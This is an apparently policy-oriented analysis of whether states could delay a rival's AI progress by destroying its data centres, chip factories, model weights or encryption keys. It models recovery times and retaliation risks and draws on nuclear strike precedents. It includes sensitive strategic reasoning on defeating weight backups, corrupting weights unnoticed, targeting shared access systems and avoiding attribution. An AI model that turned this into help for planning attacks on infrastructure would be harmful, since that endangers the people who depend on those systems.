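An attacker that could not keep a rival's chips out of action might try to destroy its models instead. But weights are far easier to copy than warheads. The closest nuclear equivalent is a bomb design, which its owner can also copy freely. A design is useless without fissile material, though, while anyone with the weights and a few servers can run the model.

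### How big the file is and where the copies are

A model with one trillion weights takes up two terabytes at the two bytes per weight assumed so far. Engineers often round the weights to one byte each for everyday use, which cuts the file to one terabyte, usually with little loss of quality. Copying the smaller file at one gigabyte per second takes about 17 minutes.

IAPS points out that nobody can memorise a terabyte of weights or recite it to a spy, as they could with an algorithm, and that moving so much data secretly is hard. This makes weights harder to steal, but it doesn't stop an owner from making backups, since the owner has no need to hide the transfer from its own staff.

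Developers routinely make many copies of a model's weights. Every group of chips that runs a model has to load the full weights, and *CloakLM* (2026) describes inference as spread over rented chips, shared data centres and distant regions. According to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, Anthropic became the first frontier developer with partnerships at all three major cloud companies in November 2025. Thiergart noted in *Security* (2025) that some researchers still kept weights on their laptops, though she expected companies to phase this out. RAND allows for untracked copies inside a company even at the second of its five security levels.

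Governments hold copies too. In October 2023 OpenAI said it gave the weights of its unreleased models only to Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. By August 2025 its o3 model was running on a supercomputer on a classified network, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). Keating's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), as quoted by van der Weij, reports that an OpenAI representative had brought the weights there in locked metal briefcases, with armed guards. An attacker would have to strike or infiltrate an American nuclear weapons laboratory to destroy that copy.

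### The odds of destroying every copy

If an attacker finds and destroys each copy with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that it destroys all *n* copies is 0.9ⁿ. The table also gives the chance of destroying every copy when the probability for each is 0.99.

| Number of copies | Chance of destroying all, at 0.9 each | Chance of destroying all, at 0.99 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
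| 5 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.61 |

If an attacker has a 0.9 probability of destroying each of twenty copies, two survive on average. The owner needs only one surviving copy, because it can use that copy to replace the other nineteen within a day. To have an even chance of destroying all twenty, the attacker would need a probability of about 0.966 for each copy.

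In practice the copies are not independent, since several may be in the same building. If the twenty copies are at only four sites, and the attacker destroys each site with probability 0.9, its chance of destroying them all rises from 12 per cent to 0.9⁴, or 66 per cent. Copies may also share an access system, the software that controls who can open or delete files. An intruder who took over that system might delete every connected copy at once, so even a 30 per cent chance of taking it over would be better than the 12 per cent chance from attacking each copy separately.

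A copy held offline, by contrast, lowers the attacker's chance of destroying every copy. Suppose the owner keeps nineteen copies on its network and one on a drive in a safe, which the attacker has a 10 per cent chance of finding. The attacker's chance of destroying all twenty is then at most 10 per cent, even if it is certain to destroy the other nineteen. This probably matters more than the shared buildings, because a drive in a safe costs the owner almost nothing and the attacker can't rule one out.

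Searching for every copy also increases the risk of discovery. RAND suggests that developers leave a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server, with an alarm that goes off when someone opens it, though it says many experts think such traps are ineffective. An attacker trying to erase every copy has to open everything that looks like one, so it is more likely to set off an alarm than a thief, who can stop after finding one real copy.

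### Deletion, corruption, theft and denial of use

Deletion means erasing the file or destroying the drive that holds it. A single backup elsewhere protects against both, as some of Amazon's customers in the Gulf found. In separate guidance, RAND advises developers to back up their weights regularly and keep the backups in secure locations.

An attacker could instead corrupt the file, altering the numbers so that the model works badly. The owner can detect this with a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from the whole file. If even one weight changes, the hash will almost certainly change. *CloakLM* notes that the weights of a deployed model stay the same across millions of requests, so a different hash is a clear sign of tampering or a fault. The attacker would have to get around this check and then stay unnoticed until the owner had replaced every good backup with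 a bad one, which would take 90 days if the owner keeps each backup for that long. The attack fails if the owner permanently keeps one sound copy of every finished model. A model still in training is more exposed because its weights change at every step, so a changed hash is not evidence of tampering.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025, but RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The models belonged to Meta and the French company Mistral. A state that is behind in AI might prefer theft to destruction, since it would gain a model that cost its rival hundreds of millions of dollars, and the rival might never find out. But because the rival keeps its original, theft does not help an attacker that fears what the rival's AI can do.

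The last option is denial of use, in which the weights survive but the owner can't run them. Destroying the chips or cutting off their power does this until the owner replaces the chips or restores the power. Destroying the encryption keys could deny use for longer. Developers encrypt their weights, and without the key an encrypted file is as useless as an erased one. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes, so it is even easier to copy than the weights, and a careful owner would normally keep spares. However, at its highest security level, RAND recommends that there be no way to recover a lost key, so that nobody can trick the company into issuing a new one. If a company followed this recommendation, an attacker that destroyed every working key would in effect destroy the weights.

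Some newer security systems could create a similar weakness. Anthropic describes a method called confidential inference, which makes encrypted data readable only inside servers that can prove they are trustworthy. If all the servers relied on one central service to check that proof, an attacker could stop every copy of the model at once by disabling that service. The owner could recover by restoring the service, or avoid the problem by running several of them.

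### What surviving weights are worth without compute

At one byte per weight, the trillion-weight model needs two eight-H100 servers instead of four. Newer chips have more memory, so a single server may be enough.

Those 16 chips could run the model for about 48 people or AI agents at once. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each token takes about two calculations per weight, or two trillion for this model. An H100 can in theory perform roughly 1,000 trillion calculations per second. If the chips achieve 30 per cent of that, 16 of them will produce about 2,400 tokens per second, or 50 for each of the 48 users. Many frontier models use only some of their weights for each token, so the real number of users could be several times higher.

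Training takes about six calculations per weight for each token of training data. Training a successor of the same size on 20 trillion tokens would therefore take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ calculations, which would occupy the 16 chips for almost 800 years.

| Task | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| Run one copy, for about 48 users or agents | 16 |
| Run a million agents at once | about 330,000 |
| Train a successor of the same size in 46 days | 100,000 |

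Horinger, with 81,000 H100-equivalents, could run about 5,000 copies of this model, but it would need about four times the compute it has to run a million agents. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state's power to depend on both how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. If a strike on data centres did not destroy every copy of the weights, the rival's best model would be as capable as before, but the rival could run far fewer copies of it.

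If an attacker fears a million AI agents doing research, destroying the compute achieves most of its aim even if every copy of the weights survives. But 48 agents could be enough for cyberattacks or help with weapons design, and the 16 chips they run on are easy to hide. Once the rival has new chips, it can also use the surviving weights to resume from the level it had already reached, without a second training run.

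### Open models and distillation

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. RAND notes that securing particular copies of such a model no longer has any value. Trying to destroy them is pointless for the same reason. Destroying weights therefore can't reduce a state's AI capability below that of the best open model it can run. If the state's best private model is six months ahead of the best open one, erasing every private copy would set its models back by about six months.

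The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that closed models are, on average, more capable than open ones, so destroying a rival's private weights would still deprive it of some capability. The loss would be smallest for a state whose developers publish their best work. Thiergart suggested in 2025 that most of China's models so far might be open, and the United States could hardly erase files that people all over the world, including Americans, have already downloaded. The United States would probably lose more from such an attack, since its leading developers mostly keep their weights private. It could fall back on an open Chinese model, but would then have to worry about hidden behaviour in it.

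Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, can preserve part of a lost model. The developer gives the larger model many questions, saves the answers, and trains a smaller model to produce similar ones. In January 2025 DeepSeek released six small models that it had made by training existing open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its much larger R1 model. This training made them far better at mathematics.

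Ten million saved answers of 1,000 tokens each, at about four bytes per token, come to 40 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. By the same rule of six calculations per weight, the 16 surviving chips could train an existing open model with 50 billion weights on all the answers in about a week. The resulting model would usually be weaker than the one that produced the answers, especially on tasks the questions did not cover. A state that had not saved any answers could try to distil a foreign company's model through paid access, as OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing in 2025, but the company might block its accounts.

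Even if a rival lost everything except its knowledge of how to build models, it could still train a new one from scratch once it had the chips. According to RAND's work on algorithmic insights, this kind of knowledge is harder to protect than weights because it is more widely distributed. That also makes it harder to destroy.

### Does tight security keep the copies few?

Protecting weights from theft arguably makes them easier to destroy. RAND advises developers to keep all copies on a limited number of closely monitored systems, and some of the experts it consulted wanted no more than a few dozen people to have access. It also recommends limiting how much data can leave those systems. At its fourth security level, the suggested limit is about 5 per cent of the size of the weights per year, so sending out one full copy would take 20 years. At the fifth, no more than 50 gigabytes may leave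 an isolated network each month, so sending out a terabyte would take 20 months. A developer with these limits could not quickly send copies out over its network when war seemed near.

The limits apply to ordinary connections, though, and at the fourth level RAND allows several protected sites, each with its own copy of the weights. At the fifth level, it proposes sealed devices that would run the model without ever releasing the weights they hold, and it expects companies to need many of these devices to serve their users. RAND knew of no such device in 2024. *AI Security Priorities* ranks developing a similar tamper-resistant module among its ten most important tasks.

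Better security could increase the number of copies, because a developer that trusts it can put its model in more places. A design published by Nvidia would let a developer install a model on a customer's premises while keeping exclusive control of the weights. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities to protect models from the most capable states, and argues that operators could build them with existing technology. Their limited connections and fixed software would make them unsuitable for most customers, but RAND recommends them for national security and emergency response.

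Security also makes each copy harder to reach. If a developer cut its copies from twenty to three, but better protection lowered the attacker's chance of destroying each one from 0.9 to 0.5, the chance of losing them all would be 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent, almost the same as with twenty copies (0.9²⁰, or 12.2 per cent).

The argument that a strike could destroy a model's weights is strongest for the newest model, which is also the one an attacker would most want to destroy. A secret project that trains on one isolated campus and keeps all its checkpoints there could lose months of work in a single strike. But even this project could send a copy of the weights to a second site every week on an encrypted drive, with the key held separately. It would then lose at most a week of training progress if the campus were struck.

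## How long would a successful strike delay the rival?

A state that lost most of its data centres would usually still have copies of its AI models' weights, and it would keep buying chips. A successful strike would therefore delay the rival only until it replaced the lost compute. How long that took would depend heavily on how fast the rival was already adding chips.

### A simple model of replacement

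Call the rival's stock of compute on the day of the strike 1, and suppose that without a strike the stock would grow by a factor *g* each year. The strike destroys a share *f*, and new chips keep arriving on the original schedule. After *t* years the rival has *g*ᵗ − *f*, which is everything it had planned to have by then minus the chips it lost. It is back at its old level when this equals 1, which gives:

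*t* = ln(1 + *f*) / ln(*g*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If the stock triples every year (*g* = 3) and the strike destroys 90 per cent of it (*f* = 0.9), the answer is 0.58 years, or about seven months.

The delay is shorter if the rival's goal requires more compute than the rival had on the day of the strike. A rival that needs *M* times its old stock will reach that goal ln(1 + *f*/*M*) / ln(*g*) years later than planned. With the same growth and damage, it would reach ten times its old stock only about one month late, because by then it would be adding chips fast enough to replace the missing 0.9 units in a month.

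The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI. A newer Epoch AI estimate is lower, with the capacity added each quarter growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, compared with about six in 2023. If that continues, the whole stock will eventually grow at the same rate. The rival would then regain its old level of compute 8.4 months after a strike that destroyed 90 per cent of it, and would reach ten times that level about five weeks later than it would have without the strike.

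Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total AI computing power at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. If that total kept growing 2.5 times a year, manufacturers would add more than 22 million in the next year. Even if an attacker destroyed every AI chip in the world, there would be more compute a year later than just before the attack, if the factories kept to their schedule.

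Slower growth would help the attacker. Epoch sees some signs of a slowdown, though they are not statistically significant. If the stock grew only 1.5 times a year, the same strike would delay the rival by 19 months if the stock were at its old level, and by about 11 weeks if it were ten times that level. Epoch's rates are for the whole world, and export controls could hold China's growth well below them.

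The model treats all chips as equally useful and assumes that every new chip will have a building, power and funding. It counts chips as lost even if they survive inside a wrecked building, as Yandex says its supercomputers did. It also ignores better algorithms and any changes the rival makes because of the attack.

### A simulation of strikes on American and Chinese compute

A simulation published online in 2026 was designed to include several of these factors. It calculated how much later each country would reach a target level of "effective compute" after various kinds of strike. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, so a new algorithm that halves the compute needed for a given result doubles effective compute. The target was the amount that might produce either an AI system better than any human AI researcher, or superintelligence.

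The forecast of global compute came from the researcher Romeo Dean, the data on large sites from Epoch AI, and the model of algorithmic progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. China starts with about 14 per cent of the world's compute. The author expects this share to fall to 9 per cent by the time of the strike, because the United States will close some of China's routes to foreign chips.

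| Strike | What the attacker destroys | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, on data centres | 50 to 90 per cent of installed compute | Very little delay |
| Minimal, on the supply chain | Leading chip factories | Longest delay nearly ten times as great, but only if the strike comes early |
| Medium | Both of the above | Not much more delay at its peak, but the strike stays effective for longer |
| Maximal | Both, followed by 90 per cent of new compute every month | Much greater delay |

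The author estimates that, overall, attacks on compute would delay a rival by roughly one to five years. In the simulation, no strike in the last year before superintelligence caused a delay of more than three years. By that stage, the simulated AI systems do much of the research themselves, and their algorithms improve fast enough to make up for missing chips.

The simple model gives a similar figure for the most destructive case. If the rival's suppliers can make only a tenth of the chips it expected, and the attacker destroys nine tenths of those, the rival receives 1 per cent of its planned deliveries. At a growth rate of 2.5 times a year, it would reach ten times its old stock about five years later than planned.

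To delay the rival by several years, the attacker would have to destroy at least several dozen data centres and factories, some of which would take more than one hit. The simulation also suggests that China would have to destroy more sites than the United States would. China would damage its own chip supply too, since it still depends on imported Nvidia chips.

These results assume that the rival is determined to keep racing despite the damage. The author concludes that strikes on compute can delay such a rival but cannot hold it back permanently. In *Refining MAIM*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) similarly questions whether sabotage can deny a rival progress at all.

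### Why attacks on the chip supply work best early

Extending the simple model to include attacks on factories shows why timing matters. If an attack removes a share *s* of all later deliveries, the rival's stock after *t* years is (1 − *f*) + (1 − *s*)(*g*ᵗ − 1). The first term is the compute that survived, and the second is the new chips still delivered. The table gives the resulting delays when *g* is 2.5.

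| Compute the rival needs, relative to its stock on the day of the strike | 90% of installed compute destroyed | 90% of new deliveries stopped | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 8.4 months | none | 30 months |
| Twice as much | 4.9 months | 22 months | 30 months |
| Ten times as much | 1.1 months | 29 months | 30 months |

If a rival already has enough chips for superintelligence, destroying its suppliers' factories doesn't delay it. If it needs ten times as many, destroying the factories delays it by more than two years, because nearly all the compute it will use has yet to be made. Destroying both the factories and the rival's existing chips leaves it with a tenth of its planned compute at every later date. A stock growing 2.5-fold a year takes 30 months to grow tenfold, so the rival stays 30 months behind its original schedule.

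There are also fewer factories to target than data centres. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the processors for Nvidia and most other American chip designers. Packaging plants then join each processor to its memory. The simulation's author estimates that at most about ten factories do the most advanced work of either kind, and that destroying them would probably remove over 90 per cent of future compute for years, even if the memory makers and ASML, the Dutch company that builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, were unharmed.

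Rebuilding would be slow. TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. But the longest delays in the table occur only if output stays at a tenth of the planned level for about five years, so a factory rebuilt in three or four years would still shorten them.

The United States would wreck its own AI industry if it destroyed TSMC's factories, because TSMC mostly supplies American companies. It could instead attack SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, and use export controls to keep foreign chips out of China. China could do great damage to American AI by blockading Taiwan or attacking its factories, though this would leave fewer chips to smuggle into China. Either move could also start a war with the United States, and a Chinese government willing to fight over Taiwan would probably have reasons that had little to do with AI.

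An attack on the factories is most useful when powerful AI is still several years away, but at that point a government has little evidence that the danger justifies a war. By the time the evidence is convincing, the rival may already have installed the chips it needs. The attacker would then have to strike the data centres instead, and could expect a much shorter delay.

### Pooling the compute that survives

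A country's compute normally serves many companies, and its leading AI developer uses much of its own share to answer customers' requests. After a strike, the government could take over the surviving chips and give them to the leading project. The simulation assumes the project would get nine tenths of them and use all of those for AI research and development.

Suppose the leading developer has 20 per cent of the country's compute. The simulation assumes that customers use 37 per cent of that share, which leaves the developer 12.6 per cent of the national total for research and training. An attacker then destroys 90 per cent of the country's compute. If the developer gets nine tenths of what remains, it has 9 per cent of the original total, so its research compute has fallen by 29 per cent rather than 90. If the attacker had destroyed only 80 per cent, the developer would have 18 per cent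 of the original total, more than it had for research and training before the attack.

In the simulation, pooling a country's chips in one project nearly cancelled out the effect of a medium strike. After an attack on the supply chain alone, the leading project could end up with more compute than if nobody had attacked. For example, China might blockade Taiwan to slow American AI, and frighten the US government into giving one company most of the country's chips.

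This result depends partly on what the government would have done without an attack. A state that feared losing the race to superintelligence might pool its compute anyway. If so, the strike would still leave the project with 90 per cent less compute than it would otherwise have had. If China centralises its chips before an attack, as CSIS expects, it will have few left to pool afterwards.

American developers may also be using up the reserve. Much of the world's compute is still outside the leading AI companies, but OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI, and Anthropic's is probably growing even faster. As these companies hold more of the country's compute, a government would have less left to give them in an emergency.

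Pooled chips might also be less useful than the ones they replaced. The attacker would have hit the largest campuses first, so many of the surviving chips would be at smaller sites, which are harder to use for a large training run. The simulation probably overstates how much pooling would help in the first few months, while engineers were still moving the work.

### How much depends on algorithms?

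The delay could be years or months, depending on how fast algorithms improve. If better algorithms halve the compute needed every eight months, the historical rate that RAND reports, they would make up for the loss of 90 per cent of a rival's chips in about 27 months. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a far higher rate for the first year after AI fully automates AI research. Its median guess is that effective compute would grow about a millionfold in that year, or tenfold every two months, if the company doing the research went as fast as possible.

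A rival that had just lost 90 per cent of its chips could not keep up that pace, because it would have less compute for running the AI systems that do the research and for testing new ideas. If research speed is proportional to the square root of compute, it would fall to about 32 per cent of its old level, and improvements in algorithms would take six months instead of two to offset the loss.

Nobody knows whether the square root is the right relationship, and a millionfold gain in a year is one person's guess about something that has never happened. The simulation's three-year ceiling depends on the same kind of rapid feedback. If progress is slower, a strike would gain more time, but the attacker would have less reason to fear that a small lead would become decisive.

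### Would the money and the electricity be there?

The simulation also assumes that the rival keeps spending as planned, though its author concedes that investors and insurers would be reluctant to pay for buildings that an enemy might bomb. In the simple model, if chip deliveries stayed at their rate on the day of the strike instead of growing, the rival would regain its old stock in about 12 months instead of 8.4. It would take nearly 11 years to reach ten times that stock, instead of the two and a half years it had planned.

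Scaring off investment could therefore delay a distant goal far more than destroying chips would. A government that thought its survival depended on AI would probably replace at least some of the private money. It might also have to replace the developers' income, because a project that uses all its chips for research has none left to serve paying customers.

New chips also need electricity. Chips already due to arrive have their own buildings under construction, so the rival can still install them unless the attacker hits those sites too. But if several phases of a large campus share a substation, destroying it would stop the existing chips and delay those meant for the next building.

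Suppose the strike is so thorough that the rival can't switch on any new chips for a year, and they pile up in warehouses. When the power returns, the rival has 1.6 times its old stock instead of the 2.5 times it had planned. It therefore regains its old level after 12 months rather than 8.4. If the power equipment took two years to replace, the rival would stay below its old level for two years, however many chips it had bought.

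Two years is possible, because large power transformers are slow to arrive even in normal times, and dozens of damaged sites would be ordering them at once. A government could shorten the wait by taking transformers from less important users, or by moving the chips to factories and power plants that already had a large electricity supply. Either option would take electricity from the rest of the economy. The simulation probably underestimates the delay, but only for a strike that hit power equipment at many sites.

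### What happened after attacks on nuclear programmes

The attacks on Iraqi and Iranian nuclear sites are the closest historical test of whether a damaged programme recovers. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. The reactor never began operating, but scholars disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011) argued in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme. Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb, but its leaders had not committed to building one. Osirak was also a poor route to a weapon, because French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it. After the raid, Iraq turned to enriching uranium at sites that outsiders knew much less about. Dan Reiter, another critic of the raid, cites figures that put the programme at 400 scientists before the raid and 7,000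 afterwards.

Defenders of the raid can reply that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later, when the Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme. Saddam Hussein might also have decided to build one even without the raid. The raid probably stopped Iraq from using the Osirak reactor to make a bomb, but also made it try much harder to get one another way. An attack on data centres could have the same mixed effect if it led a government to take over a project it had left to private companies.

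In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann studied attacks on nuclear facilities since 1942 and found that the most successful ones may have come well before the target state posed a serious threat. They saw this as a problem for attackers because other countries are unlikely to approve of bombing a facility that still looks peaceful. A state attacking chip factories would have the same problem.

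The strikes on Iran show how hard it is to measure a delay, even after an attack. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme on 13 June 2025, and American bombers hit Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan nine days later. President Trump said the sites had been "obliterated". A preliminary American intelligence assessment, leaked within days, put the delay at a few months. The director of the CIA said Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, and the Pentagon later estimated a delay of one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

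Some of these estimates are compatible because they measure different things. Iran might need only months to restart a few centrifuges but years to rebuild everything it had lost. A damaged AI programme would likewise resume some work almost at once, even if it took much longer to return to its original schedule. An attacker and its critics could therefore honestly report very different delays from the same strike.

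Iran also had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, most of the way to weapons grade, and inspectors could not confirm where it was after the strikes. Model weights that survived a strike would give an AI programme a similar head start, and they would be easier to hide.

An AI programme would probably recover faster than a nuclear programme that had lost the same share of its capacity. Iran had to make its own centrifuges, whereas American developers can buy chips by the million as long as the factories are working. But the rebuilding would be harder to hide. A state can put a small enrichment plant inside a mountain, while much of the work of replacing gigawatts of compute would be visible to satellites. The attacker could see the new data centres going up and decide whether to strike again.

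Even a two-year delay might be much shorter than the attacker wants. The United States and Israel were attacking Iran again less than nine months after the strikes of June 2025. If each strike delayed a rival's AI by two years, an attacker that wanted a ten-year delay would have to strike five times.

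## Could the attacker avoid unacceptable retaliation?

A strike that destroyed most of a rival's data centres would leave nearly all of its weapons intact. The rival could respond with nuclear or conventional weapons, cyberattacks, economic pressure or an attack on the attacker's own compute.

### Retaliation without nuclear weapons

If China attacked American data centres, the United States could bomb Chinese ones in return, or the bases from which the attack came. China could do much less to the American mainland with conventional weapons. If the United States struck first, China would probably fire missiles at targets within range, such as American bases in Japan and on Guam. That would kill American troops and turn a dispute over data centres into a regional war. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said in August that he feared a regional war more than a mass attack on the United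 States, because one side might use nuclear weapons locally and the fighting could escalate from there (Breaking Defense, 2026).

Distance matters much less in a cyberattack than in a physical attack. CSIS's *Red Kraken* calls China the world's most prolific state hacker. If Krejsa is right that Chinese hackers are already inside the American grid, China has already prepared part of its response. The United States has shown similar skill, assuming it was behind Stuxnet. Cyber retaliation suits a victim that wants to hit back without starting a wider war, but its access to the attacker's systems may have stopped working by the time it needs it.

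China could also withhold goods that American industry needs. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) lists transformers, copper cabling, rare-earth magnets and fibre optics among the materials data centres depend on. China makes about 90% of the world's rare-earth magnets. In April 2025 it responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of several rare earths and the magnets made from them, and the following month Ford had to close a Chicago factory for a week. Similar restrictions after an American strike could slow the growth of American compute for years.

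The United States could respond to a Chinese strike by cutting China's banks off from dollar payments. Sanctions like this also hurt the state that imposes them and usually take months to have much effect. They probably would not deter a government that thought its survival was at stake, but they could make a strike that gained only a few months seem not worth it.

### When might either state use nuclear weapons?

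American policy allows a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the first Trump administration said it would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*. The review's examples included attacks on civilian infrastructure and on the systems that command nuclear forces. The Obama administration had not used this language in 2010, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*. The association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* reports that the Biden administration also kept the option of using nuclear weapons first after a non-nuclear strategic attack.

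That remains the policy. Colby told the Senate in March 2026 that he planned no formal review and thought the 2018 declaratory policy was "very good". The Arms Control Association (2026) reports that in August he and Admiral Richard Correll, who commands American nuclear forces, reaffirmed that the United States might use nuclear weapons first in such an emergency.

A Chinese attack that disabled dozens of American data centres, or the grid that supplies them, could fit the 2018 description. An American president might also see it as an attack on the armed forces. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general quoted by Fortune (2026), argues that data infrastructure will connect the Pentagon's missiles, aircraft, space systems and drones. But the policy permits a nuclear response and does not commit the president to one, and a president would have many other ways to respond. Correll told reporters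 that he thinks about managing escalation "much more broadly than our nuclear capability".

China has pledged since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, at any time or under any circumstances. Taken literally, this rules out nuclear retaliation for any non-nuclear attack, including one on critical infrastructure, but American officials are sceptical. In its 2023 report on Chinese military power, the Pentagon judged that China would probably consider a nuclear response if a non-nuclear attack threatened its nuclear forces or their command systems, or had effects close to those of a nuclear strike. An attack on the Horinger campus alone would not meet either condition, but an attack on power and communications across China might meet both, particularly if the Chinese armed forces relied on the same networks.

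Nuclear-armed states have often suffered conventional attacks without using nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan fired missiles at each other's territory for four days in May 2025, hitting air bases and other targets, and then agreed to a ceasefire. Russia did not use nuclear weapons after Ukraine disabled its data centres, though the two countries were already at war. These cases suggest that nuclear retaliation for a small conventional strike on data centres is unlikely. They are weaker evidence about a disarming strike, because none deprived a great power of something it considered essential to its future.

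### Attribution, deaths, location and scale

The victim's response would depend partly on whether it knew who had attacked. Delaney lists ways China might attack American AI, from least to most severe: cyberattacks on training runs and data centres, sabotage that nobody can trace (for example, by hired criminals), assassination of researchers, conventional missile strikes, nuclear attacks on AI infrastructure, and nuclear explosions high above the United States to destroy electronics. Delaney thinks China is much less likely to choose the more severe options.

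An attacker can hide a small act of sabotage more easily than a large campaign. If investigators have an independent 5 per cent chance of tracing each act, an attacker that sabotages the 36 largest known sites has an 84 per cent chance of being traced at least once. The victim may also respond without proof. If several American campuses failed in the same week, officials would suspect China at once. A missile attack would leave little doubt, because few states have missiles that could reach the sites.

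Deaths also affect how a government responds. In June 2019 Iran shot down an unmanned American aircraft, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike because, he said, killing about 150 people would be disproportionate. That December a rocket attack killed an American contractor in Iraq. The United States blamed a militia backed by Iran and bombed it, then killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani about a week after the rocket attack. Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq in response, without killing any Americans, and Trump did not strike back. The two cases differed in other ways, including an assault on the American embassy in Baghdad, but one contractor's death seems to have mattered more than the loss of an aircraft worth over $100 million.

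Data centres have few workers for their size, so a strike on one might kill few people directly. Delaney suggests that people who want sabotage to remain possible should favour building data centres in remote places, away from critical civilian and military infrastructure. The attacker has less control over indirect harm. In October 2025, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a fault at an Amazon data centre in Virginia disrupted banking, logistics and government operations. An attack on a shared cloud site or a regional grid could also cut hospitals off from computing or power, and the victim would count any resulting deaths as part of the attack's toll.

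A strike on the victim's own territory would probably provoke a stronger response than one on its compute abroad. Iran's attacks on Amazon in the Gulf hit American property outside the United States, during a war the United States was already fighting. A president would find an attack on a data center in Texas far harder to tolerate. Delaney notes that attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. A strike would then add less to the retaliation the attacker already faced.

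A larger strike gives the victim more to avenge and leaves it with less to lose by retaliating. If China disabled one American AI campus, it could threaten to attack others if the United States retaliated, but that threat would carry little weight if it had already disabled nearly all of them. An attacker can therefore limit retaliation by striking secretly, killing nobody and hitting only a few remote sites, but such an attack would gain it little time.

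### Who would lose more from an exchange of strikes on compute?

The victim could respond by attacking the attacker's AI. The table gives America 72 units of AI compute and China 10, matching their percentage shares, and shows how much three exchanges would leave each side.

| Exchange | American compute left | Chinese compute left | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 10 | 7 to 1 |
| Each side loses half | 36 | 5 | 7 to 1 |
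| Each side loses 8 units | 64 | 2 | 32 to 1 |
| United States loses 10%, China loses 90% | 65 | 1 | 65 to 1 |

If each side lost half its compute, the United States would lose seven times as much as China, and its companies and stock market would suffer far more damage, but it would keep its sevenfold lead. If both lost the same number of chips, China would be almost out of the race. The last row is closest to what conventional weapons could do now, because American forces can reach more of China's compute than Chinese forces can reach of America's.

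American companies could also replace their chips more easily, unless China was losing the exchange and attacked the factories in Taiwan, which would risk a much larger war.

An attacker with very little compute has little to fear from retaliation in kind. Russia, for example, could attack American data centres without risking an important AI industry of its own, so to deter it the United States would have to threaten something else that Russia valued.

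### How much retaliation is worth risking?

How much retaliation an attacker can accept depends on what the strike would gain. If the purpose of the strike is to prevent a feared outcome, such as a rival's superintelligence ending the attacker's independence, the strike pays only if:

*s* × *p* × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance of the feared outcome without a strike (earlier it meant the chance of retaliation), *L* is the loss if that outcome happens, *s* is the chance that a strike prevents the outcome when it would otherwise have happened, and *C* is the expected loss from retaliation.

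A strike reduces the expected loss from *p* × *L* to (1 − *s*) × *p* × *L*, but the attacker also has to bear *C*. The strike is worthwhile if it reduces the expected loss by more than *C*. If *p* is 0.3, *L* is 100 and *s* is 0.4, the reduction is 12, so the strike is worthwhile only if *C* is below 12.

Suppose the attacker thinks a nuclear war would be as bad as the feared outcome, a loss of 100. Even with no other retaliation, it could accept at most a 12 per cent chance of nuclear war. If it thinks a nuclear war would be three times as bad, the limit is 4 per cent. If it is also certain that cyber and economic retaliation would cause a loss of 5, only 7 remains for the nuclear risk, and the limit falls to 2.3 per cent.

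A strike that delays the rival without stopping it has a lower *s*, because the feared outcome can still happen later. The delay prevents that outcome only if something else happens in the meantime, such as an agreement or the attacker catching up. If the strike has an 80 per cent chance of gaining two years, and the states then have a 50 per cent chance of reaching a lasting agreement in that time, *s* is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. If the strike gains only seven months, and the chance of an agreement in that time is 15 per cent, *s* falls to 0.12 and *C* must be below 3.6.

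The attacker could strike again whenever the rival recovered, risking retaliation each time. If it took five strikes to raise *s* to 0.4, and each brought the same retaliation, the expected harm from each retaliation would have to be below 2.4. A strike could even make *s* negative if it made the rival's government more determined to pursue superintelligence, much as Iraq intensified its nuclear programme after the Osirak raid.

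Governments could reach opposite decisions about the same strike because they disagree about the danger.

| The attacker's view | *p* | *L* | *s* | *C* must be below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.3 | 100 | 0.4 | 12 |
| The rival's AI is unlikely to be decisive | 0.05 | 100 | 0.4 | 2 |
| The strike would gain only seven months | 0.3 | 100 | 0.12 | 3.6 |
| Ruin is likely without a strike | 0.8 | 100 | 0.4 | 32 |

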